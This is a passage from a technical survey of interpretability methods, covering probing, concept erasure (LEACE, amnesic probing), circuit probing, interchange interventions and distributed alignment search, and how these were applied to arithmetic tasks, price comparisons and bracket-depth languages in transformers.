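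In Jiang's experiments, INLP removed up to 100 directions for a variable whose linear traces can be erased by removing only one. The other directions may have held other information the network needs. A random subspace controls for the number of directions removed, but not for the information in them. Some of the drop on bracket depth at 32 directions could therefore come from losing information about the current token or its position. Removing only the ten directions that LEACE requires would be a cleaner test.

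The size of the drop in performance also depends on the removal method. The *LEACE* experiments removed all linear traces of part of speech from every layer of several language models, fitting the removal layer by layer so that later layers could not restore them. For LLaMA-7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method that also removes all linear traces raised it to 3.24, while removing random directions had no effect. Used alone, the older method would have greatly exaggerated the importance of part of speech.

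The gap between a probe's weights and the directions that affect the output also appears in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truthfulness probe in this model as it answered "True" or "False" to factual statements under instructions to deceive. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a model that rebuilds each activation from a few directions out of a large set, here 16,384. Removing directions that both matched the probe's weights and strongly influenced the output changed up to 27 per cent of answers. Removing directions that matched only the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent. Removing directions chosen by both their match to the weights and how active they were changed 17.6 per cent.

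### Circuit probing

Another approach is to remove the weights that compute a variable. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick developed a method for this called *circuit probing* in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023).

The researcher chooses a variable and one attention or MLP block, freezes the network's weights, and trains a mask that keeps or removes each neuron in the block. Training favors masks that make the block's outputs similar on inputs that share a value of the variable and different on inputs that don't. A penalty limits the number of neurons kept. The remaining neurons form the candidate *circuit*.

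To check whether the circuit computes the variable, the researcher records the circuit's output for one example of each value, then assigns each new input to the value whose recorded output is nearest. If this works, the researcher removes the circuit from the full network and measures the loss of accuracy. The mask that selects the circuit adds no weights, but it has some freedom to fit the variable because there are so many subsets of neurons to choose from.

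Lepori and colleagues used the method to choose between two candidate algorithms for the same arithmetic function. They trained a one-layer transformer to compute a² − b² modulo 113, which has two natural solutions:

```
a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b)
```

For a = 5 and b = 3, one program computes 25 − 9 and the other 8 × 2, and both give 16. The first has the intermediate variables a² and −b², and the second has a + b and a − b. These were the results for the attention block, as percentages:

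| Variable | Circuit's accuracy | Linear probe's accuracy | Network without the circuit | Network after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 99 | 100 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| −b² | 99 | 100 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| a + b | 1 | 0 | 100 | 35.3 |
| a − b | 1 | 0 | 100 | 35.2 |

The network appears to square its inputs before combining them. For a + b and a − b, the search returned an empty circuit, so removing it changed nothing. When fine-tuned, the trained network learned to compute a² faster than a new network did, but learned a + b more slowly. Interventions that replace one value of a variable with another supported the same conclusion.

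In the last column, LEACE did a lot of damage by removing variables that no linear probe could find, which is odd. Sampling noise probably explains this. The LEACE fit used about 5,100 examples, or about 45 for each of the 113 values of a + b. With so few, the average activations for each value differ by chance, and LEACE can remove up to 112 of the 128 directions to make them equal.

A linear probe would have been enough to choose between these two algorithms. Linear probing and circuit probing give different results on a second function, a² + b modulo 113, which doesn't require b². A linear probe still decoded b² perfectly, because each value of b has its own vector and the probe can learn which square belongs to it. Circuit probing scored 54.9 per cent. The baseline is 50 per cent because b and 113 − b have the same square modulo 113, and a circuit that only identifies b will match whichever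 of the two was used as the example, but not the other.

Amnesic probing wrongly suggested that the network used b², because removing the linear traces of b² also damages the representation of b. Removing the circuit found for b² also ruined the network's accuracy, even though that circuit doesn't compute b². The ablation is informative only if the circuit has already passed the accuracy test.

Circuit probing can also be more selective than removing a variable from the activations. Lepori and colleagues trained one network on two tasks that share the intermediate variable *a* modulo 29. The first task also needs *b* modulo 31, and the second needs *c* modulo 23. Removing the circuit for *b* modulo 31 left accuracy at 3.2 per cent on the first task and 28.1 per cent on the second. Removing the circuit for *c* modulo 23 left it at 48 per cent on the first and 4.8 per cent on the second. Using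 LEACE to remove either variable from the activations left accuracy below 5 per cent on both tasks.

The method cannot reliably show that a network lacks a variable. In GPT-2 Small, it found a circuit in the sixth layer's attention block that tracks whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and removing that circuit made the model worse at choosing between "is" and "are". In the larger GPT-2 Medium, the method found no such circuit for verbs, but it may have missed one.

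### Interpreting a large drop and a zero drop

What a drop in accuracy means depends on whether a new probe can still find the variable:

| Effect on the task | A new probe still succeeds | A new probe does no better than guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Large drop | The network depends on the removed directions, but not necessarily on the variable | The network needs the variable's linear traces at this layer, or something removed with them |
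| No drop | No evidence about the variable | The later layers don't need the variable's linear traces at this layer |

A large drop in accuracy is convincing evidence that the network uses the variable only if removing random directions does much less harm and restoring the correct values recovers most of the accuracy. Even then, it doesn't confirm the candidate program, because a network that uses target positions in some other procedure would also fail without them. The sorting program specifies the output for a changed target position, but not for a missing one.

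If erasing a variable causes no drop in performance, the result is evidence against the program only if the erasure worked. Even then, it is evidence only against the claim that the network reads the variable linearly at that layer. The network may use a nonlinear encoding, as the Mamba network that still solved parity may have done, or recompute the variable later from other positions. These possibilities matter for bracket depth, where some studies report large drops and others almost none.

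## Testing use by replacing a variable

When a researcher replaces one value of a variable with another, the candidate program gives the exact output that the network should produce. The program has no output if the variable is missing.

Take a program that counts the a's and the b's in a string and outputs the first count minus the second. The researcher runs the network on a *base* input, aaab, and swaps in values from a run on a *source* input, abbb. The program makes these predictions:

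| Values taken from the source | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 − 1 | 2 |
| Both counts | 1 − 3 | −2 |
| Only the count of a's | 1 − 1 | 0 |
| Only the count of b's | 3 − 3 | 0 |

Swapping only the count of a's should give 0, which is neither run's output. A network that ignores the swap still outputs 2, and one that copies the source run's answer outputs −2. The swap is therefore a stricter test than patching a whole activation vector, which can produce −2 however the network computes its answer.

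The last two rows of the table show a weakness in this pair of inputs. Swapping the count of b's also gives 0, and the two swaps give the same result for any two strings of a's and b's with equal length. Directions that hold the count of b's would therefore pass a test for the count of a's. With the source abbbb, the program predicts 0 for swapping the count of a's and −1 for swapping the count of b's, so the test can distinguish the two.

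Suppose the network holds the count of a's along a direction v of length 1. The swap removes the base's component along v and adds the source's:

```
h' = h − (h · v) v + (h_source · v) v
```

The rest of the vector stays as it was in the base run. A variable that occupies several directions needs the same operation on each.

### Interchange accuracy and causal abstraction

This kind of swap is an interchange intervention. *Interchange accuracy* is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap equals the program's output after the same swap. This measure needs a baseline because the base and source often have the same value of the variable. In those pairs, the swap doesn't change the program's output, so a swap that has no effect on the network counts as correct. For a yes/no variable whose two values are equally common, this happens in half of all pairs.

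Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use interchange interventions to test for *causal abstraction*. This relation depends on an *alignment*, which assigns each variable of the program to some part of the network, together with a function τ that translates activations into values of the variable. The program abstracts the network if, for every input and every intervention,

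```
τ(network after the intervention) = program after the translated intervention
```

Intervening on the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the program. An interchange accuracy of 100 per cent means that this holds for all the swaps tested.

A small example from Geiger and colleagues shows how much depends on the alignment. Their network computes whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1:

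```
h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2
h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2
output = h1 + h2 − 1.8      (true if positive)
```

The network is right on all four input pairs. The candidate program has two intermediate variables, each a copy of one input, and the obvious alignment assigns them to h1 and h2. Suppose the base input is 0, 1 and the source input is 1, 1. When the program's first variable is replaced with its value from the source, the program outputs true. The same replacement in the network takes h1 = 0.60 from the source and keeps h2 = 0.94 from the base. The network then outputs −0.26, which counts as false.

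The program fails under this alignment but passes under another. The network's weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so rotating (h1, h2) back gives two coordinates that equal x1 and x2 exactly. If the researcher swaps the first coordinate and then rotates again, the network outputs 0.08, which is true. Every other swap works too.

### Learning which directions to swap

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search*, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it as follows:

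1. Choose a layer, a position and the number of directions k that the variable may occupy.
2. Start with a random rotation matrix R.
3. Pick a base and a source, and run the program to find the output after the swap.
4. Rotate both activations with R, replace the first k coordinates of the base's with the source's, rotate back, and run the network's remaining layers.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the network's output match the program's, and repeat from step 3 with new pairs.

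The network's own weights stay frozen. If the program has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates. Grant and colleagues describe the remaining coordinates as an extra subspace for activity unrelated to the program's variables.

Distributed alignment search looks for directions whose replacement changes the output as the program requires. Unlike a probe, it does not predict the variable's value.

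Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a small network that receives four objects and decides whether (w = x) = (y = z). The candidate program computes the two inner equalities as intermediate variables, and the learned alignment reached an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent. They also fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by one word. The variable was whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". Interchange accuracy was again 100 per cent, but the learned subspace split into a part for each word, so the network appeared to represent the two words there rather than the relation between them.

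A subspace can get a perfect score by holding a variable's inputs rather than the variable itself. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, and swapping both counts in the string program also swaps their difference. The equality network passed a further check for this problem, which found that its subspaces did not split into representations of the separate objects.

### Four programs for one question

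In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) were the first to compare candidate programs in a language model with billions of weights. They used Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters that is long out of date. The prompt gave a lower and an upper price and asked the model to say yes only if a third price lay between them. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time.

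The researchers wrote four programs that all solve the task perfectly. One checks whether the price is above the lower bound, then does the rest in a single step. Another checks the price against each bound separately and combines the two yes/no results. A third computes the midpoint of the bounds and compares the price's distance from it with half the width of the interval. The last stores the two bounds as a single variable.

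The lower-bound program makes a prediction as distinctive as the 0 in the string example. Suppose the base has bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 2.00, and the source has bounds of 1.00 and 4.00 and a price of 9.00. The answer to both is no, but the swap should produce yes, because the source's price is above its lower bound and the base's price is below its upper bound.

The search tried seven layers and every position from the price to the end of the prompt. It also learned how many directions each variable needed. These were the best scores:

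| Program | Variable to swap | Interchange accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Price above the lower bound? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both bounds | The two yes/no checks | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | Midpoint of the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Stored bounds | The pair of bounds | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The results clearly favour the two programs with yes/no checks. They cannot distinguish between those two, because the lower-bound program is a coarser description of the one that checks both bounds. The low scores for the other programs apply only to the positions tested. The bounds come earlier in the prompt, so after a swap at a later token, attention can still reach the original bounds.

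Each variable needed 5 to 10 per cent of the 4,096 dimensions, or about 200 to 400 directions to represent one yes-or-no value. The rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries, so there was a serious risk of overfitting. To check for this, Wu and colleagues ran the same search on a version of the model with random weights. Accuracy there reached at most 69 per cent, barely more than the 66 per cent from always giving the most common answer, and fell to zero when they changed the prompts. In the trained model, the alignment still worked after such changes. One alignment learned with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 scored 0.95 with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. Another, learned with yes and no as the answers, scored 0.83 when the answers were "True" and "False".

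A low score is weaker evidence than a high one because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the search can miss a variable with a strongly nonlinear encoding.

### Why an accurate probe can give a useless swap

A simpler approach, which needs no search, is to swap along the direction of a linear probe's weights. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) explains why this often fails for regression probes and how to improve it.

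Their argument follows from the formula for a probe's weights. In a ridge probe, λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights, and an ordinary least-squares probe is the case λ = 0. Measure the activations along their principal components, which are uncorrelated with one another, and subtract the mean from everything. The problem then splits into a separate problem for each component. If z_j is example j's coordinate along one component and f_j is the variable, the weight w minimises

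```
Σ_j (w z_j − f_j)² + λ w²
```

Setting the derivative to zero gives w (Σ z_j² + λ) = Σ z_j f_j. Dividing both sides by the number of examples n gives

```
w = covariance of z and f / (variance of z + λ/n)
```

Without the penalty, the weight is the covariance divided by the variance, so a component that barely varies can get a very large weight. A component unrelated to the variable still has a small covariance with it by chance, typically the product of their standard deviations divided by √n.

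Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the variable has a standard deviation of 1. The network uses a component with a standard deviation of 2 and a covariance of 1.6 with the variable, while another component is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.001:

| Component | Covariance | Variance | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by the network | 1.6 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.399 |
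| Quiet noise | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 10 | 0.001 |

The unregularised probe points about 88 degrees away from the component that the network uses. This barely affects its predictions, because the noise component contributes only about 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 to each one. However, a swap along the probe's direction mostly exchanges one tiny noise value for another, so the network's output stays the same. A regularisation penalty of 100 shrinks the probe's weight on the noise component by a factor of 10,000 and leaves its weight on the component that the network uses almost unchanged.

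Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. The first is a four-layer transformer that predicts the next symbol emitted by a random process with three hidden states. The best prediction depends only on the probabilities of those states given the symbols so far, so the correct output is known for any probabilities a researcher inserts. The second is the language model Llama-2-7B, prompted to complete the birth years of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. They compared least-squares probes, ridge probes and distributed alignment search on both networks. The *intervention loss* is the squared error between the network's output after an intervention and the output it should then produce.

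| Network and method | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Angle from learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Toy, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 28.9° |
| Toy, alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 0° |
| Llama, least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama, ridge | 0.251 | 7.07 | 26.3° |
| Llama, alignment search | 0.689 | 6.42 | 0° |

In both networks, the probe that decoded best gave the worst interventions. On Llama, swapping along its direction gave a loss of 13.7, the same as doing nothing. The ridge probes came close to the directions that distributed alignment search had learned, although they were trained only to decode. The researchers used interventions only to choose the ridge penalty. Too large a penalty made the interventions worse again.

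Testing on new examples revealed the problem in Llama but not in the toy network. The least-squares probe's error on Llama rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's error stayed near 0.28. In the toy network, the least-squares probe was still about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on new sequences, so a researcher who chose the penalty by decoding accuracy alone would have picked the wrong probe.

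The noise argument does not fully explain the toy result, because the toy dataset contains every sequence of up to eight symbols and has no sampling noise. Emneby and colleagues leave open why low-variance directions still covary with the target there. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5 per cent of the probe's squared weight. This variance may be only rounding error, because layer normalisation subtracts the mean and so leaves one direction with no variation.

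The Llama interventions also only partly worked. Even the learned direction left a typical error of about 2.5 decades, compared with 3.7 decades without any intervention.

These results bear on several negative findings about counting. Dai and Fan moved activations along a probe's count direction and saw almost no change in the models' answers. The models may not use the count at that position, or the probe's weights may have pointed along directions in which the activations vary little. Repeating the experiment with probes trained under a range of regularization penalties would help decide between these explanations.

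### Swaps through a dormant pathway

Swaps can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

```
h = (x, 0, x)
output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3
```

Only h3 carries the signal. h1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and h2 could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose we swap along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, using x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. The activations differ by 4 in h1 and by 0 in h2. The swap spreads this difference over both units, adding 2 to each, so (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source's. The swap has used the variation in h1 to activate h2, a path that the network never uses on ordinary inputs.

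They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Their prompts introduce two people, such as Mary and John, then mention John again as the giver of something and stop just before the recipient's name. The model correctly continues with "Mary". The candidate variable is whether the repeated name was introduced first or second. Distributed alignment search learned one direction for it in the hidden units of an MLP and another in the residual stream. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units and an output matrix with 768 rows, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden units cannot affect the MLP's output. The table gives the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100 per cent means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

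| What the researchers swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Only the part that the next step can read | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

The residual-stream direction passes every check. For the MLP direction, most of the effect disappears when the part that later layers cannot read is removed, and swapping the entire MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. If the MLP passed on the variable, swapping its entire activation should have worked too.

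In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They note that the MLP direction had an interchange accuracy of only 4.2 per cent, compared with 74.8 per cent in the residual stream, so a researcher who used the standard measure would never have accepted it. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that halves the model's preference can matter even if it never changes the answer by itself.

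Wu and colleagues also argue that the check for unreadable parts can reject a genuine direction. In the toy network, they remove the unreadable part of the h3 direction and repeat the swap, which gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the swap gives 5 again if the shortened direction is scaled back to length 1. The same procedure also gives 5 for the illusory direction, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction in its hidden layer. The example is therefore weak evidence about the check in larger networks. Their broader point holds, because a genuine representation can have a component that does not affect later layers.

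Testing a program's variable in the residual stream avoids much of this problem. Every update at a position passes through that stream, so no signal can go around the swap at that position and layer. If the swap is made in an MLP instead, the signal can bypass it through the residual connection.

### Alignment maps that fit any program

A rotation assumes that each variable occupies its own set of directions. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, and a network might encode a variable in a way that no rotation can isolate. An obvious remedy is to replace the rotation with a more flexible, nonlinear *alignment map*. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this makes the test empty if there is no limit on the map. Under five assumptions, any program for a task abstracts any network that solves it:

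- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to give every variable a place.
- The network solves the task.

Intuitively, because an activation identifies its input exactly, a complicated enough map can look up the values of the program's variables for that input and put them in separate coordinates. After a swap, the map can send the new combination of values to an activation that makes the network produce the required output. The map then carries out the program's computation, much as a strong probe can compute a variable that the network never computes.

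The assumptions are mostly reasonable. Sutter and colleagues show that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory when the vocabulary is much larger than the activation vector, but language models seem able to produce all their tokens in practice. Their experiments also succeeded where the fifth assumption fails. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, a nonlinear map reached perfect interchange accuracy on randomly initialized Pythia models of every tested size, but it was less accurate on the small trained models that had failed to learn the task.

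The best reply is that the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that one learned from limited data will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map did badly, which suggests that it had memorised the names. The random-weight version of Alpaca had failed in the same way when the prompts changed. A good test of a candidate program would be to learn the alignment on short strings and then measure interchange accuracy on longer strings or unseen tokens.

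Restricting the map to rotations is the other common safeguard. In the largest Pythia model tested, with 410 million parameters, rotations reached nearly perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained. Their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training but was sometimes higher, so some of it may come from the rotation itself. Sutter and colleagues favour linear maps when there is reason to expect a linear encoding, but they know of no general rule for balancing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

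A rotation can handle a variable whose values form a circle or a curve, because it only has to isolate the subspace in which the variable lies, and the swap copies all the coordinates of that subspace at once. The restriction to rotations seems to be a modest limitation for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so.

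### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

Linear maps that are not rotations can also mislead. With a rotation, a swap reads and writes along the same direction. A general invertible linear map allows it to read along one direction p and write along another, q:

```
h' = h + [(h_source − h) · p] q        where p · q = 1
```

If p separates the inputs by some property, q can include a large component along any direction that steers the output, even if the network never connects p to that direction. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call the resulting false variables parasite features. Their paper, *Parasite Features*, proves that such maps exist whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough along p, and shows that rotations can have the same problem under stricter conditions.

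They first demonstrated it with a rule that makes no sense in English, that a feminine subject requires a plural verb. In a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates made the subject's grammatical gender determine whether the verb was singular or plural.

Their second case is a variable researchers had seriously proposed. When Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers, a natural program computes whether the ones digits produce a carry. The sum 27 + 64 has a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map found it.

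To see why, the researchers set the two coordinates to many different values and recorded the answers. One direction in this plane separated sums with a carry from sums without, and moving along a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. Removing the whole plane lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random planes left it at 99.12. The researchers could make the answer change by amounts other than 10 with the same carry signal. These results suggest that the model does not use the plane to add, although other components may have compensated for its loss. The model could still compute the carry somewhere else.

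High interchange accuracy therefore needs the support of a removal test, which shows whether the network depends on the subspace during ordinary operation.

### Comparing networks instead of aligning one

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds that several programs can align with the same network, so even a genuine alignment may not be unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tries to tell programs apart by comparing networks that run them, without using an alignment.

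The method creates a variant of one of two networks by changing only components that do not affect its behaviour, so the variant runs the same program. It then checks whether the variant's activations resemble those of the original more than those of the other network, judging resemblance by whether a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. The variant should be closer to its original about half the time if both networks run the same program, and almost always if they run different ones. Repeating this in both directions gives a score from 0 for different programs to 1 for the same one.

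The researchers wrote six RASP programs that decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built 100 transformers for each program, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. Different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average against one another, but only 0.01 against the counting programs. The method can therefore distinguish sorting networks from counting networks of similar accuracy.

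These networks started from compiled programs, and ordinary training may arrange the same computation quite differently. The method's test on pretrained models is less conclusive. On the task of completing sentences with the right name, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier work had found that the families solve this task in different ways, but their different architectures or training data could also make their activations less alike.

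## Bracket depth and why the studies disagree

Several researchers have removed bracket depth from trained transformers, and their results range from a complete collapse in accuracy to no loss. But the networks performed different tasks, some of which need depth much more than others.

### Dyck and Shuffle languages

*Dyck-k* is the set of balanced strings with k types of bracket, in which every closing bracket matches the most recent bracket that is still open. A program can check such a string with a *stack*, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing the top one at each closing bracket. The depth is the number of brackets on the stack, and the *stack top* is the bracket that the next closing bracket has to match. Dyck-(k, m) is Dyck-k with the depth limited to m. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) argues that this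 limit brings the language closer to human language, because people rarely embed clauses more than three deep.

A *Shuffle-k* string interleaves k balanced strings, each with its own type of bracket, so brackets of different types can cross. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) gives the example `([)]`, which belongs to Shuffle-2 but not to Dyck-2. Checking a Shuffle-k string takes one counter per bracket type and no stack.

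As Jiang points out in *Refit the Probe*, the prefixes `([` and `[(` have the same depth but different stacks. Even the separate depths of the two bracket types are the same:

| Prefix | Depth of ( and of [ | Legal next in Dyck-2 | Legal next in Shuffle-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `([` | 1, 1 | `(` `[` `]` | `(` `[` `)` `]` |
| `[(` | 1, 1 | `(` `[` `)` | `(` `[` `)` `]` |
| `([]` | 1, 0 | `(` `[` `)` | `(` `[` `)` |
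| `([)` | 0, 1 | not a legal prefix | `(` `[` `]` |

Hayakawa and Sato (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, give the rule for which brackets can come next in Dyck-k: an opening bracket is always legal, no closing bracket is legal at depth 0, and exactly one type of closing bracket is legal at any greater depth. Depth therefore determines whether a closing bracket is legal, and the stack top determines its type. In Dyck-(k, m), which limits depth to m, an opening bracket is also illegal at depth m. The network's output never has to distinguish depth 3 from depth 4 if both are below the limit.

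In Shuffle-k, a closing bracket is legal whenever the depth of its own type is above 0, so the legal brackets again depend only on which of the k depths are zero.

### Finding the stack top with depth

A Dyck network may still need to compute the exact depth as an intermediate step towards its output. Yao and colleagues prove that transformers can process Dyck-(k, m) in two quite different ways. One of their designs has m + 1 layers and no depth variable. In each of the first m layers, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched brackets on either side and the layer checks for a match, so matching proceeds outwards from the innermost pairs.

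Their other design has only two layers and relies on depth. In layer 1, an even average over everything so far, as in the depth program, gives position i its depth divided by i. The MLP turns this into a point c_i on a circle, at an angle that depends only on the depth, so the dot product of two points is largest when their depths are equal. In layer 2, position i gives each position j up to and including itself the score

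```
20 m² (c_i · c_j) + 2 open_j + j/n
```

where open_j is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one, and n is the input length. A match in depth outweighs everything else, opening brackets then beat closing ones, and the last term favours the most recent. For the prefix `([{}`, the depths are 1 2 3 2. The last position has depth 2, and the most recent opening bracket with depth 2 is `[`, so the next closing bracket must be `]`.

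This program uses depth to find the stack top only in the queries and keys of layer 2. If a transformer implements the program, removing depth between the two layers will ruin the choice of closing bracket, but removing it after layer 2 will not.

### Removing depth from Shuffle-k networks

Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on Dyck-1 and three Shuffle languages, then probed them for the depth of each bracket type. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, quotes some of their linear-probe selectivities, which range from 48.8 points on Dyck-1 to 85.8 on one of the stacks in Shuffle-6. Singh describes the control probe as trained on randomly altered labels, so these figures mostly measure how far the real probe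 beats guessing. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn did not claim that the networks use the decoded depths.

Singh tested whether transformers use bracket depth, studying one-layer networks that output the set of legal next brackets at every position and made no errors on held-out strings. Singh trained a softmax probe for the depth of one bracket type and took the top singular vector of its weight matrix, the direction that affects the probe's scores most. Removing this direction from the final hidden states reduced the fraction of error-free strings almost to zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

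Per-position accuracy fell much less than whole-string accuracy, which magnifies small losses. A network that made independent errors at 10 per cent of positions would get only about 4 per cent of 30-token strings entirely right.

Singh concludes that the stack representation is causally necessary. However, the edited vectors went straight to the output matrix, and no other part of the network ran on them. Opening brackets are always legal in Shuffle-k, so the only thing the output matrix has to determine for each type i is whether its depth is above zero. It does this with one weighted sum:

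```
closing bracket of type i is legal   if   w_i · h + b_i > 0
```

Any network that always gets this right must have the answer in linearly readable form by this point. A depth probe must make the same distinction to separate depth 0 from the other classes, so its main direction probably overlaps heavily with w_i. Removing that direction would therefore remove the answer, however the network computed it.

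Singh also takes the collapse as evidence that the network has no other encoding of depth. That doesn't follow, because the output matrix has fixed weights and could not switch to a second copy stored along other directions.

Bhattamishra and colleagues describe a one-layer network that would probably fail in the same way, even though it never computes a depth. Its attention is spread evenly over the tokens so far, which gives it, for each bracket type, the number of opening brackets minus closing brackets, divided by the length so far. Its MLP replaces negative values with zero, so the result is positive exactly when a closing bracket of that type is legal. The network computes 1/3 for both `()(` and `()()((`, although their depths are 1 and 2, and the same brackets are legal after both.

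Singh's networks also have a start token and position vectors, so they could recover the exact depths, but removing a direction just before the output cannot show whether they do. A more specific test would count the errors for each type of bracket separately. If the network keeps separate counters, removing the depth of round brackets should affect only the prediction of `)`. Singh's measure counts a position as wrong if any bracket there is wrong, so it cannot show whether the errors are limited to `)`.

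### Removing depth from Dyck networks

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on Dyck-(20, 10) and on four harder languages, with up to 40 bracket types and depths up to 18. Their main measure was *long-distance accuracy*, the fraction of closing brackets predicted correctly when the matching opening bracket is at least ten positions back. The networks trained on Dyck-(20, 10) scored between 98.2 and 100 per cent.

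A regression probe on the final layer of a Dyck-(20, 10) network predicted depth with a correlation of 0.67 and an R² of 0.44. On the harder languages, R² was between 0.71 and 0.89, and removing the probe's directions did not reduce long-distance accuracy.

In most of the networks, the second layer's head puts more than 98 per cent of its attention on the stack top. When Sharma and colleagues blocked that connection, long-distance accuracy fell by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a randomly chosen connection.

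They also swapped an opening bracket for one of another type, ran the networks on the altered strings, and copied in activations from the original string at the position of the closing bracket. Copying activations from any point before the second layer's attention restored almost none of the correct answers, while copying them from any point after it restored all of them. The researchers note that the full recovery is automatic, because nothing after that point reads other positions. The failure of the earlier copies shows that the type of the opening bracket reaches the closing position in the second layer.

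### Comparing the designs

Neither group tested the other's task, so we can only explain the disagreement by comparing the designs. Sharma and colleagues probed the output of the final layer and seem to have removed the directions there too. If so, both groups edited the vector just before the output matrix. At that point, the correct output for Shuffle-k depends on whether each depth is zero, whereas the closing brackets that Sharma and colleagues scored depend only on the type of the bracket on top of the stack. Removing depth there would not hurt predictions of those brackets even in a network that runs Yao's two-layer program, because the network would already have used the depth to find the top bracket.

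Depth affects some of a Dyck network's predictions even at the last layer, such as whether to end the string at depth 0 or open another bracket at the maximum depth. Long-distance accuracy does not count these predictions, so it could not detect damage to them.

| Study | What the network predicts | What runs after the removal | Effect of removing the probe's directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | The legal next brackets in Shuffle-k | The output matrix | Almost no string entirely right |
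| Sharma and colleagues | The next bracket in Dyck-(k, m) | Apparently only the output matrix | No loss of long-distance accuracy |
| Jiang | The depth itself, up to 10 | Three more layers | Accuracy falls by about a third |

The removal may also have been incomplete. Sharma and colleagues do not report training a new probe afterwards. A regression probe for depth supplies only one direction to remove, and in Jiang's networks a new probe could still read depth perfectly after the removal of a single direction. The direction Sharma and colleagues removed may also have carried little of the activations' variation, because a probe restricted to the ten principal components with the most variance had an R² of only 0.08.

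Sharma and colleagues' own results for the stack top suggest the same problem. A probe could identify its type from the residual stream with 100 per cent accuracy, but removing the probe's direction did far less damage than blocking attention. They infer that the network uses the stack top in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream. But the output matrix takes only the residual stream as input, so the type must be there for the network to predict the right closing bracket. The network therefore does use the type at that point, and the removal had little effect because a single direction could not erase a variable with 20 possible values.

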